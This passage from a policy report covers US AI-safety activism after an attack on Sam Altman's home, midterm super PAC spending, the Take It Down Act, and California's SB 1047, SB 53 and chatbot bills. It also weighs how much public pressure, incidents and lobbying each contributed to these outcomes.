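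This possibility gives campaigners a reason to reject violence explicitly whenever they describe an extreme danger. It is a weaker reason to stop describing it, because people can't prepare for a risk that nobody mentions. Critics and campaigners might agree more easily about posts that joke about killing executives or list their addresses, since such posts add nothing to a warning.

The attack forced campaign groups to defend themselves. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledged that he had joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Anyone could join the server, so the connection is weak, but a group that recruits through open chat rooms will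 find it hard to avoid being linked to everyone who joins them.

The AI Daily Brief reports that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch now saw little to gain from activism by non-experts, because experts were already discussing the risks, and saw large downsides because of outbreaks of violence. David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, warned that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Nate Soares, who also works in AI safety, said that killing for a cause makes leaders feel it would be cowardly to accept its demands.

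Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for the part of a movement that goes further than the rest. Rogers told Transformer that such a group can draw attention to an issue and help its moderate allies, or discredit the whole movement, particularly through violence. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The tactic was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then made progress on policy. The example does not support violence, because blocking a road is very different from trying to burn down a house.

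The attack did not visibly reduce public support for regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, about the same as in its survey before the attack. This is only weak evidence against the discrediting form of displacement. Many respondents may not have heard about the attack, and other news could have raised support while the attack lowered it. The attack may have done more harm by taking up the campaigners' time and damaging their reputation in Washington, which a national survey doesn't measure.

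### What Congress did

Congress has passed at least one law against a specific harm from AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage victims and their parents campaigned for it with a simple demand and sympathetic stories, and the First Lady and several large platforms supported them. The industry put up almost no organised opposition, and the bill passed the House 409 to 2.

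In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws. State officials of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had opposed it. The margin overstates their strength, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the proposal, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail. Still, the vote shows that groups with different grievances can together block a proposal without agreeing on what should replace it.

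Passing rules for the most powerful AI systems has proved harder. Members of Congress had proposed several by early December 2026, but none had become law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely, so 41 senators can block a bill. A bill that passes the Senate can still fail in the House or be vetoed. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or dilute a law than for its supporters to pass one.

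The industry's money helps maintain these obstacles, though it doesn't reliably win elections or loyalty. Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, its rival with funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked at 12 competitive races called by the next morning and found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine.

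Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. In New York, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost a congressional primary in June, even though Public First had spent $15 million on his side. Bores's defeat also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give it another $25 million after protests from the company's own employees.

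### What California did

California's legislature offers a useful comparison because it passed both a law on the most powerful models and a law on chatbots that talk to children. The table shows four bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

| Bill | Main requirement | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety precautions for the most expensive models, with penalties if they cause catastrophic harm | Veto, September 2024 |
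| SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers | Signature, September 2025 |
| SB 243 | Safeguards for users of companion chatbots, including a procedure for suicidal users | Signature, October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm and similar dangers | Veto, October 2025 |

Lobbying best explains the difference between the two bills on powerful models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed SB 1047, although polls suggested that most Californians supported it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, used their report to write SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, which mainly required transparency from companies and did not carry the same penalties. Public concern may have kept the subject on the agenda, but it was not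 enough to make the stricter bill law.

Incidents played a larger part in the chatbot bills. Parents of teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots told lawmakers what had happened, and their lawsuits kept the cases in the news. Their stories had identifiable victims, clear culprits and specific remedies. The industry still influenced the result. On the same day, Newsom signed the bill that required safeguards and vetoed the one that could have kept many chatbots away from children, saying that it might lead to a total ban.

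### Pressure, incidents or lobbying

No single explanation fits all of these outcomes. Public pressure best explains the local votes on data centres, because residents wrote many of the measures and then voted on them. It explains much less about national law. Most Americans wanted more regulation well before 2026, but lawmakers' interest rose sharply only in the autumn of that year, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Incidents therefore seem to influence when politicians act, while lobbying and the number of people who can block a law influence how far they go.

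Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposals for statewide pauses in 14 states, from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Filing a bill is easy, so the count is better evidence that legislators want to be seen acting than that rules have changed. The result in Maine is more impressive, because a few determined constituents might have changed a single vote.

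The midterms may have changed politicians' calculations. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded to the election results by pointing out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Both can be right, because fear of voters might lead a senator to support a rule on electricity bills, which many constituents have asked for, but not a rule on runaway agents, which few have mentioned.
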